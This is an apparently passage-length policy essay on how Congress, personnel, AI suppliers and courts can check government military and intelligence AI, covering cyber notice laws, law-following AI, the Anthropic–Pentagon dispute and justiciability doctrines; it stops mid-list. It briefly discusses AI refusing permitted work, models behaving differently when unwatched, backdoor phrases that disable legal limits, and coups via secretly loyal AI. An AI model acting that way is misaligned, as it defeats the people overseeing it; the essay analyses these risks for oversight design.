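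Watford points out that the same cyber tool can collect intelligence, prepare for an attack and carry it out, all within minutes or seconds. If the tool reads files on an intruder's computer and then disables the computer, lawyers could class the first step as intelligence collection and the second as a military operation, each with its own oversight rules and committees. These categories made more sense when one agency's spies gathered information and another agency's forces acted on it weeks later.

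With a full determination, Congress would know what the system was allowed to do but not whom it would hit, since attackers often work through other people's computers. Unless the law required logs and regular reports, Congress also would not know how many counterattacks the system had considered and rejected, or how often it had nearly targeted the wrong country.

One part of the covert action statute would transfer well. The president must have a written plan for responding to the unauthorized disclosure of each type of activity. An autonomous cyber defence needs a similar plan, because officials may have only minutes to persuade a third country that the attack on its computers was a mistake. Neither Deeks's 2023 outline nor Gillibrand's bill appears to require one.

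### Repairing the procedure

The simplest fix is for the president to approve the tool rather than each use, as Deeks proposes. This keeps the number of signatures manageable, and the programmatic approvals that Watford describes are a precedent for it. But one signature could authorize years of changing uses, as Bush's 2001 memorandum did for CIA detention. Congress could limit each approval to a task and a place, and have it expire after a year, which would at least give the president a reason to ask how the tool had performed before signing again.

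Congress could also define what triggers notice. Patel argues that it will have to decide which AI-assisted decisions or incidents it wants to hear about. A law could require notice when a tool contributes to a civilian death, when officers reject fewer than 1 in 100 of its suggestions, or when an autonomous system acts in a country the president did not list. Members would not need to understand neural networks to use these triggers. But the agency would do the counting, and an officer who knew about the rejection threshold could reject a few good suggestions to stay above it. The country trigger would be harder to evade if the system kept complete logs.

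A better rule would make the agency repeat the same tests after each model update and notify the committees only of large changes in the results. Requiring notice of every update would overwhelm the committees, and an agency allowed to decide which updates matter could decide that none do. Suppose the tests include 1,000 images of civilian trucks, and the old model mistook 30 of them for launchers while the new one mistakes 45. If the law required notice of any increase above 10, the agency would have to report this one. The committees would still not learn of an update that passed the tests and then failed in a country whose trucks looked different.

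Together these repairs would resolve most of the objections about numbers and updates. They would also make the procedure much less like a covert action finding, because it would rely mostly on routine test results and incident reports for what the president's signature was supposed to provide.

### Military cyber notice law as a closer model

Congress has already written rules of this kind for military cyber operations, including the secret ones that it exempted from findings in 2018. A 2011 law had tried to settle whether those secret operations needed findings, but it was too vague. House and Senate negotiators complained in 2018 that the Pentagon could still propose only operations it was prepared to carry out openly, and that the executive had "squandered years" arguing about the issue.

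Other checks take the place of the finding. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, the president or the secretary of defense must authorize a secret operation. The secretary also has several duties to inform the defense committees, most of them in sections 394 to 396 of Title 10:

| Provision | What the committees receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Section 394 | A briefing on military cyber activities | Every quarter |
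| Section 395 | Written notice of each "sensitive" cyber operation | Within 48 hours after it |
| Section 396 | Combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons | Every quarter |
| Section 396 | Notice that the military has used an approved cyber weapon | Within 48 hours after the use |

A 2019 law covers broader grants of power. If the president delegates authority over cyber operations to the secretary, Chesney writes, the secretary must tell the Armed Services Committees within 15 days. The secretary must also report any concept of operations he approves under that authority within 15 days, including its objectives and the countries where US forces may act. For an autonomous cyber defence, this may be the closest existing equivalent to Deeks's determination, because Congress could learn the rules before the system attacks anyone.

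Chesney presents the cyber laws as a success, in contrast to Congress's weak record on conventional war, and says the two branches "cooperated effectively". The laws suit AI better than the covert action statute does because they treat cyber operations as a continuing activity, with routine briefings and faster notice of serious events. They also separate the review of a weapon from the report of its use, so Congress can ask about a tool even in a quarter when nobody uses it.

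But Chesney's evidence is mostly that Congress passed the laws. He acknowledged in 2020 that judging how well the notice rules worked would take more research, including interviews with the people who carry them out. He also conceded that the secretary's approval may not engage the White House's self-interest the way a president's signature does.

Section 395 in the U.S. Code also leaves gaps. An operation is "sensitive" only if it meets one of several conditions, such as a medium or high probability of political retaliation or medium or high collateral effects. The Pentagon makes these estimates. It assesses the risk of retaliation in the plan for each operation, but an autonomous counterattack would have no plan of its own. Actual collateral effects count as well as predicted ones, so the Pentagon might still have to notify Congress if the counterattack shut down an air traffic computer.

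The operation must also target a foreign terrorist organization or a country, including its proxy forces. In 2018 Cyber Command disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation that was formally a private company. Lawyers could disagree about whether a similar target would count today. They could disagree even more about an autonomous system that was directed at one country's hackers but disabled another country's computers.

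Section 395 also uses the War Powers Resolution's term "hostilities". The Pentagon does not have to give the 48-hour notice for operations against a country with which US forces are in publicly acknowledged hostilities. A president who tries to avoid the 60-day limit by denying that a conflict amounts to hostilities must therefore still report sensitive cyber operations. If he acknowledges hostilities, he no longer has to give the notices, but he loses his argument against the 60-day limit.

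Section 396 covers only cyber tools intended for use as weapons. The Pentagon could describe an autonomous defence as a security product, even if it can disable computers abroad. The legal reviews concern whether a weapon is lawful, not how often it makes mistakes. None of the provisions expressly requires the Pentagon to report whether AI chose the target. The provisions also do not bind the CIA, and they exempt covert actions, which are reported to the intelligence committees under the older rules.

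The cyber laws forbid very little outright. Chesney found no US law, for example, that specifically prohibits planting malicious software in another country's power grid. Under a similar law on AI, the Pentagon would report its actions to Congress, usually afterwards, and Congress would have to decide whether to object.

For a tool like the target nominator, the cyber model is still the better starting point. The secretary could report test results every quarter, new tasks or countries within 15 days, and serious mistakes within 48 hours. Congress would have to add accuracy to the legal reviews and write a parallel rule for the intelligence agencies. The president's signature is worth keeping for the few systems that could start a conflict on their own, including a cyber defence that can attack computers abroad. With so few, he could read each approval before signing it, and a report 48 hours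 after such a system acted could come too late to prevent a war.

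## Soldiers, officials and suppliers who can refuse

A president who has approved an operation still needs pilots to fly, analysts to write reports, lawyers to clear targets, and companies to supply the software. Any of them can refuse, even if Congress and the courts don't know about the operation. AI weakens this check because it lets the government do the same work with fewer people.

### The duty to disobey an unlawful order

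Disobeying a lawful order is a crime under US military law, which presumes that orders are lawful. A sergeant who refuses an order because she thinks it illegal therefore risks conviction if a military judge disagrees. But she must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one that a person of ordinary sense would know to be criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. If she obeys it, following orders is no defense.

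Few orders that rely on AI would look criminal to the person who receives them. An officer may see only a building on a screen, a score beside it and a button to approve the strike. If the building is a school but nothing on the screen suggests that it is, the order will not seem manifestly unlawful to him.

Lawyers deal with most orders whose legality is in doubt. In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved harsh interrogation methods for Guantánamo Bay. The Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, threatened to put his objections in a signed memo, and Rumsfeld withdrew the approval in January 2003.

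A threat to resign can also work. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that a secret NSA surveillance programme was lawful. President Bush renewed it anyway, but agreed to change it after Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, after officials spoke to The New York Times.

Civil servants have some right to refuse unlawful orders too, although O'Keefe et al. (2025) call its exact extent unclear. The executive can also make refusal riskier. Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks. That November, six Democrats in Congress, including Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, released a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called it seditious, and the Pentagon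 opened an investigation of Kelly, a retired Navy captain.

### What changes when software replaces staff

Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the executive's own workforce is one of the main checks on it. O'Keefe (2026) argued in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that soldiers and civil servants have different interests from the president, have their own duty to obey the law, and lack many of the president's legal protections. An AI system built only to obey would not fear prison, worry about its reputation or have a crisis of conscience.

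The best-known example comes from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 case on presidential immunity. She imagined a president ordering the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune, the SEALs would have a duty to refuse. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) replaces the SEALs with AI agents trained to be loyal, which might carry out the order. In the paper's less dramatic example, the tax authority's software picks the president's opponents for audits and leaves no record of a decision to do so.

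The chance that someone will refuse or report an illegal order depends on how many people are needed to carry it out, as well as on each person's courage. Suppose an illegal surveillance operation needs 50 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 64 per cent. If software does most of the work and the operation needs only five people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. People in one office influence each other, so the real figures would differ. Copies of a single model are even less independent, because if one follows an order, the rest probably will too.

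### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and his co-authors propose that AI agents in government should refuse to break the law, even when the people in charge tell them to. They call such a system a law-following AI and contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves the user. A henchman might still obey most laws, but only because getting caught would hurt its user.

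Ordinary law already requires human employees to follow their employer's instructions unless those instructions are illegal. The same is partly true of organisations. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law.

Laws impose duties on persons, and software is not a person, so O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. A critical review, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), called this the proposal's central innovation. Many crimes also require intent. O'Keefe et al. suggest looking at the act instead, so that an agent would comply with a law against fraud if it never made false statements to obtain somebody's property.

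The proposal concentrates on central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law and would not require AI agents to follow every law. O'Keefe et al. are also open to letting an agent run some legal risk when the law is uncertain. Congress could impose the requirement through its spending power, by funding government AI agents only if an agency first proved, with a specified test, that they met it.

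Even an AI that followed the law perfectly would let officials do a great deal. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. If an official told the AI to combine those records into profiles of everyone who had attended a protest, it might find no law against doing so. O'Keefe accepts that the law will always have gaps and that capable AI systems will be good at finding them. Partly for this reason, he now also wants Congress to approve some government systems before use, a scheme that a later section covers.

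### People who obey and machines that refuse

People often follow orders that they should refuse. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. A few refused to fire, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown to safety. Most of the others took part or did nothing. The Army concealed the massacre for more than a year, until Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had not been there but had heard about it, wrote to members of Congress and other officials. A court-martial convicted one officer, Lieutenant William Calley, and rejected his defence that he had followed orders.

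My Lai is evidence against relying on soldiers to prevent a crime by refusing to take part, but it does suggest that crimes involving many people are hard to hide forever. Ridenhour learned of the massacre because soldiers talked about it. If software had done the killing, fewer people could have talked, and investigators would have needed the software's logs.

AI could also obey the law more reliably than people do. It does not get tired, frightened or angry about a friend's death. Engineers could give a model 1,000 unlawful orders before deployment and count how many it accepted, a test no army could run on its soldiers. But the test helps only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent follows the law when nobody is watching, or that it has no back door, such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal restrictions.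 The government could also retrain a model it controlled after the test.

It is also unclear whose reading of the law the model would follow. The president claims authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If a law-following AI accepted his lawyers' opinions, it would have accepted the Justice Department's 2002 advice that Congress could not regulate the interrogation of captured enemies. If it rejected them, a company's engineers would have helped decide what the law requires of the president. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress could require law-following AI despite this objection, but they acknowledge that the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

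A refusal can also be wrong. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that at a House subcommittee's discussion of AI in April 2026, Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model could keep US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. A law-following AI would refuse only on legal grounds, but this doesn't fully address his concern, because the model could still misjudge the law. The law of war forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage expected, and a model could get that comparison wrong as easily as an officer.

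The objection has less force against O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's firmest demand, that AI follow the law when the government uses it for coercive powers at home, such as surveillance, policing and prosecution. Wrongly refusing a request there usually causes a delay. For military targeting, a model could state its legal objection and leave the decision to a named officer, with a permanent record of both. This would keep a person in command, although a single willing officer could then carry out an unlawful order. It would not suit a ship's missile defences, where even a short delay could sink the ship.

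### AI-enabled coups

The extreme case is a leader who uses AI to take power illegally. Coups have always needed soldiers, and soldiers who stay in their barracks can make one fail. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle even in an established democracy. They described three ways it could happen:

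- A head of state or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Somebody who controls an AI project builds in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their safety tests and later obey him.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it until nobody can resist them.

Law-following AI would refuse to take part in a coup, because coups are illegal. This would mainly address AI that is openly loyal to a leader, and would do little against secret loyalties unless auditors could find them. The Forethought report therefore also recommends auditing for hidden loyalties, widening access to the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers.

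No armed force could carry out such a coup with today's systems alone, because drones still need crews to arm, repair and launch them, and those crews can refuse. The argument is about AI that could replace most of a country's soldiers and officials, so it gives little reason to fear a coup using Maven. But once the government depends on such AI, there may be nobody left to refuse, so Congress has a reason to write the rules before then.

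### Two limits in Anthropic's contracts

A company that supplies AI can also refuse, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the main test so far of what happens when one does. The Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic says its Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks.

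Anthropic's contracts did not cover two uses of its AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a public statement on 26 February 2026 (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). One use was mass domestic surveillance. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but he warned that it could combine scattered, legally purchased data into a comprehensive picture of any American's life. He thought that combining data in this way was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

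The other was fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. He objected because frontier models were not yet reliable enough, not on principle, and wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

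These limits did not affect most military work. Claude was available for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and according to press accounts it was used in both the Maduro raid and the war with Iran. Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, the two exceptions had never delayed the military's use of the models.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

The Pentagon wanted contracts without such exceptions. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in a letter to Congress from Common Cause (2026), a group that campaigns on government accountability.

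The Maduro raid that month made the disagreement worse. Fortune (2026) reported that a Palantir executive took an inquiry from Anthropic as disapproval of Claude's role in the raid and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or expressing concerns to other companies outside routine technical talks. Both accounts could be true if the executive mistook a technical question for a complaint.

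The dispute then moved quickly:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 23 February | xAI accepts "all lawful purposes" for Grok on classified systems |
| 24 February | News breaks that Hegseth has given Anthropic until Friday, 27 February, to accept the same terms |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; the Pentagon reaches a deal with OpenAI |
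| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Anthropic is a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |

Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from defence work. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company. The Pentagon also threatened to force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry in the interests of national defence.

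Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The contradiction is partly rhetorical, since a government could coherently think that it needs a product and that the supplier is unreliable. But it could not sensibly carry out both threats at once, because one would compel Anthropic to supply the Pentagon and the other would exclude it as a supplier.

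Hegseth first directed the Pentagon to bar contractors, suppliers and partners from working with Anthropic, with up to six months to move away from its products. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. It applied only to customers who used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. A California court struck down one designation in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, which Anthropic has challenged, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*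 (2026).

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it had kept Anthropic's two red lines and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract, so outsiders can compare these claims with the quoted terms.

The contract says that the Pentagon will not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit is weak because it applies only where another rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each attack.

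OpenAI said the contract would hold the Pentagon to the laws and policies of early 2026 even if they changed. But in the published wording, the date of the directive appears in a sentence on testing, and the clause on human control has no date. The missing date became more important in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

OpenAI's technical limits may be more effective. The company provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them and has employees with security clearances working with the government. A drone that has to keep searching for targets after an enemy jams its radio needs a model on board, which the contract does not provide. But a model in a data center could still choose targets for drones that stay connected, and OpenAI's software or staff would have to detect this.

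The company won more on surveillance in an amendment on 2 March. The amendment bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, the example Amodei had given. It also bars the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies from using the system unless they sign a new agreement. The surveillance ban covers only "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon could argue that it may still collect Americans' data by accident while looking for foreigners.

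The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that "all lawful use" leaves plenty of room for interpretation, and the commentator Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the wording highly unusual. The phrase may explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits but not Anthropic's. Most of OpenAI's published limits refer to existing law and policy, which the government's lawyers interpret, while Anthropic's would have applied even to lawful uses.

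OpenAI says it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. Its staff with security clearances may be better placed than a congressional committee to notice misuse, but secrecy rules would probably keep them from telling the public why the company ended the contract.

### Should a company be able to say no?

The Pentagon's argument starts from the fact that voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not Anthropic's board. If the law permits a military operation, it is hard to see why a software company's contract should prevent it. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

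A commander who plans around a model also needs to know that it will work. The government cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. It also cited a potential operation that, in Anthropic's view, would have broken Claude's terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Amodei had written that Anthropic never objected to particular military operations, so the two sides also disagree about the facts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

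Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells, particularly when it knows its product will fail at a task. A truck maker, for example, can tell the Army not to drive its truck across a river. Dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The brief argued that current systems cannot safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) describes the brief and a letter to Congress in which more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, opposed the designation.

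Directive 3000.09 does not require "meaningful human control". Common Cause and two other groups that supported Anthropic told Congress that it did, and that Anthropic was merely asking the Pentagon to honour the directive. Anthropic was asking for more than the Pentagon's policy required.

It would be fairly ordinary for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic and hire another company, and both sides' principles support that. Amodei conceded that the Pentagon had the right to choose its contractors, and he offered to help with the transition. The case for the designation is weaker, because the designation also restricts what other companies may use when they work for the Pentagon. It could deter the next supplier from refusing, as could Trump's June memorandum on ending agreements with uncooperative companies.

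One supplier's refusal is a weak check on the president when another will sign on the day the deadline expires. The check would be stronger if every capable supplier insisted on the same limits. But that would give a handful of companies real power over military policy, which the Pentagon objects to. They could use that power to block lawful operations that voters support.

This is why several people outside the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted Congress to decide. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), published by the technology think tank ITIF, Daniel Castro argued that limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons belong in law, not in executive pressure or private contracts. He also wanted the Pentagon to publish a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability. At the April discussion, the law professor Spencer Overton told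 members of Congress that their constituents expected Congress, not companies, to protect them. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits.

Until Congress passes limits like those in the 2026 bills, Americans' protection against some uses of military AI will depend on contract terms that most of them cannot see and that the government and its suppliers can change.

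### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

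The accord would give nobody the legal power to make a company fix dangerous weaknesses that an auditor found in its controls. The auditor would examine the developer, not its government customers, so a company with a sound model could pass its audit even if the Pentagon used that model carelessly to pick targets.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. Clayton answers to the president, who can dismiss him. As director, he has authority over the intelligence agencies' priorities and budgets but no general power over private companies. The government would need a statute, such as the Defense Production Act, or a contract term to make a developer change or withhold a model.

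Congress can call Clayton to testify, and the law requires him to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. He could argue that this duty doesn't cover negotiations with a company about the safety of its models, because they are not intelligence activities. He may not need formal powers to influence developers, because he also coordinates agencies that buy their models.

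## What courts can and cannot review

Anthropic obtained rulings from two courts within seven months of the Pentagon's decision to exclude it. But when people sue over a US strike that injured them or an intelligence agency's search of their messages, judges usually dismiss the case before deciding whether the government acted lawfully.

Suppose the flour driver in Yemen, whom an intelligence agency's model mistook for an arms courier, had his son in the truck, and the son lost a leg in the strike and now sues the US government in Washington.

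### Standing

A federal court can hear a case only if the claimant has standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy.

Secret surveillance makes this very hard to show. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702, a 2008 law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications inside the US without individual warrants. They thought the government was probably intercepting their calls with clients and sources abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the harm was not "certainly impending". It would have happened only if the government targeted their contacts, used section 702 rather than another power, got a judge's approval, succeeded in intercepting the contacts' communications and picked up the claimants' own calls.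 If an AI system searched the collected messages, claimants would also have to show that it had searched theirs.

A leak can give plaintiffs the proof they need to challenge secret surveillance in court. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that Verizon was giving the NSA its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued, and an appeals court in New York ruled in 2015 that the NSA's programme went beyond what Congress had authorized.

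The driver's son has an obvious injury, but he must link it to the United States, which may never have acknowledged the strike. He would find it harder to get a court order against future use of the model. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked could not get an order against chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again.

### Political questions

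Under the political question doctrine, courts decline to decide disputes that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or that no workable legal standard can settle.

In August 1998 President Clinton ordered a missile strike on a medicine factory in Sudan that he linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. The D.C. Circuit dismissed their case in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), holding that judges cannot decide whether a strike was wise, although they can decide purely legal questions, such as whether the government had authority to act. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the court, would instead have dismissed the case because he thought the owners had no valid claim. He warned that dismissing claims based on statutes on the majority's ground would favor the president over Congress.

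The same court followed *El-Shifa* in *Jaber v. United States* (2017). A 2012 drone strike in Yemen had killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. The family asked for a declaration that the strike was unlawful, but the court refused to review the choice of target. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a separate one lamenting the result. She doubted that the executive could police itself and wrote that "congressional oversight is a joke". She thought precedent kept judges from providing that check, so the president and Congress had to create ways to hold officials accountable.

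The son's case looks much like *Jaber*, but he might have a new argument because the agency used AI. If Congress had required the agency to test the model and nobody had done so, he could argue that officials broke a legal duty rather than that they chose the wrong target. This argument might still fail, because the Jaber family also relied on a statute. A precise rule, such as one requiring a named officer to approve each target, would be easier for a judge to apply than a general ban on unlawful killing.

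### State secrets

The government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would create a reasonable danger to national security. The head of the department must make the claim personally. A judge then decides whether to accept it, sometimes without seeing the evidence. If the case cannot continue without that evidence, the plaintiff loses even if the lawsuit has merit.

The Supreme Court set out the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

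In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo detainee wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The prison's location was widely known, and the European Court of Human Rights had already found that it was there. The Supreme Court still let the government block the testimony, because confirmation from people who had worked for the CIA would carry more weight than press reports.

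The son would want to know which version of the model the agency used, what score it gave his father, and how long the analyst spent checking. The government would reply that the answers would show arms couriers how to avoid detection. After *Zubaydah*, that claim could still succeed even if news stories had described the model.

### Deference, and the problem of damages

A judge who reached the merits would probably ask whether the strike was reasonable given what officials knew at the time. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful activities, largely because it accepted the government's view that such help frees resources for violence.

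Courts defer in this way because of officials' experience. If the analyst accepted the model's score in ten seconds, he contributed very little judgment for a court to defer to. The government could answer that its experts used their judgment earlier, when they tested the model and decided to rely on it, and that answer would be fair if they had kept the test results.

Even a son who proved the strike was unlawful might get no money. The government cannot be sued for damages unless Congress allows it, and the main statute allowing such suits excludes injuries in foreign countries and injuries from combat in wartime. Suing the AI company would probably fail too. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Families sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United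 States* (1992), a federal appeals court said that judges could hear such a case, but ruled that the combat exception protected the government and, for similar reasons, the manufacturers.

### Why members of Congress lose war powers suits

In 1999 President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. The House rejected a declaration of war by 427 votes to 2, and a measure to authorize the air strikes failed on a 213–213 tie. But it also refused to order an end to the campaign, and Congress funded it. Representative Tom Campbell and 30 other members sued, arguing that Clinton had violated the Constitution and the War Powers Resolution.

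The D.C. Circuit held in *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000) that members of Congress lacked standing to challenge the 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. Congress could have banned the campaign, cut off its funds or impeached Clinton, so members who had failed to persuade their colleagues could not ask a court to intervene instead. One judge added that courts had no workable standard for deciding what counts as war or hostilities, though a colleague disagreed.

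The court had a good reason to stay out of a dispute within Congress. But it overstated what a congressional majority can do, because the president can veto a ban.

The Iran war is somewhat different because both chambers voted in June 2026 to direct Trump to stop. In *Dellums v. Bush* (1990), a trial judge refused a request by 54 members of Congress to block the Gulf War but suggested that a request from a majority might be different. Members who sued now could cite that opinion, but they would have to explain why a resolution that probably has no binding force after *INS v. Chadha* should count, and why *Campbell*, a later decision by a higher court, does not defeat their suit.

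The new House could also vote to sue in its own name. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let the House challenge Trump's spending on a border wall without an appropriation, though the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the dispute ended. A claim about spending that Congress never approved may therefore do better than a claim about the meaning of "hostilities".

The Iranian civilians who joined NIAC Action's suit can claim personal injuries, which members of Congress cannot. The civilians would still have to persuade the court that their challenge is about the legal authority to start the war, a kind of question that *El-Shifa* left open.

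### Trials, detention and employment

Secrecy can weaken the government's position in a criminal trial. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets the judge read secret evidence in private and approve a summary for the defence. If the defendant needs the evidence and the government will not release it, the judge can dismiss the charges. If an AI model picked out the defendant's phone calls, prosecutors therefore have a reason to explain how it did so.

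The defendant must first learn that the government used the model. In *Clapper* the government assured the Supreme Court that it would notify defendants when it used section 702 evidence, but prosecutors had not been doing so and began only in late 2013.

A trial also reveals little about the people the software did not flag. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and government files, finds crimes and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to look for crimes by its opponents and leave its allies alone. Each opponent might have broken some law, and a defence of selective prosecution rarely succeeds. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant generally needs evidence that prosecutors did not prosecute people in similar situations before he can demand the government's files.

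Judges have also examined intelligence used to detain people. In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), the D.C. Circuit rejected the military's evidence against a Guantánamo detainee because the reports contained too little information about their sources to judge their reliability. A bare score from an AI system would have the same defect. In later decisions, courts deferred more to the government and presumed that its reports accurately recorded what sources had said.

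Courts sometimes hear claims from government employees as well. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review the merits of a security clearance decision, but that same year it let a fired CIA employee argue that his dismissal had violated the Constitution. An analyst who lost her job for objecting to an AI system might therefore win a case about her rights without the court ruling on the system.

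### What the surveillance court could see

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court regularly reviews secret intelligence work. The chief justice selects its 11 judges from the federal district courts, and they usually hear only from the government. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must generally show the court probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power.

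Under Section 702, the judges normally review the agencies' written rules once a year. These rules cover how the agencies choose targets, protect Americans' data and search what they have collected. The judges do not approve individual targets, of whom there were more than 260,000 in 2023.

Suppose the NSA wanted an AI system to read everything it had collected under section 702 and flag possible arms dealers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could read the rules for the system, order the government to explain the software and appoint an outside expert to advise it. The government would also have to report violations to the court. One of the court's opinions, released in 2023, described improper FBI searches of section 702 data, including one for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

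The judges would not normally see the messages, the reasons for each flag or how often the system was wrong, although they could demand test results. The law defines a search of this data as using one or more terms to retrieve communications. A model that reads everything may need no search term, so the government could argue that the limits on searching for Americans do not apply to it. The court could reject that argument, but it would first have to learn how the system worked.

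The court would have no role if the NSA ran the same model on data bought from brokers, one of Amodei's main worries. The court also has no authority over most surveillance conducted abroad under the president's own orders, and it does not review what the military does with a name the software has flagged.

### Anthropic's case in California

Anthropic filed two suits because Hegseth had used two statutes against it. One, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an excluded company go straight to the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic's challenge to the use of the other, section 3252, went to Judge Rita Lin in California.

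In California, Anthropic made five claims:

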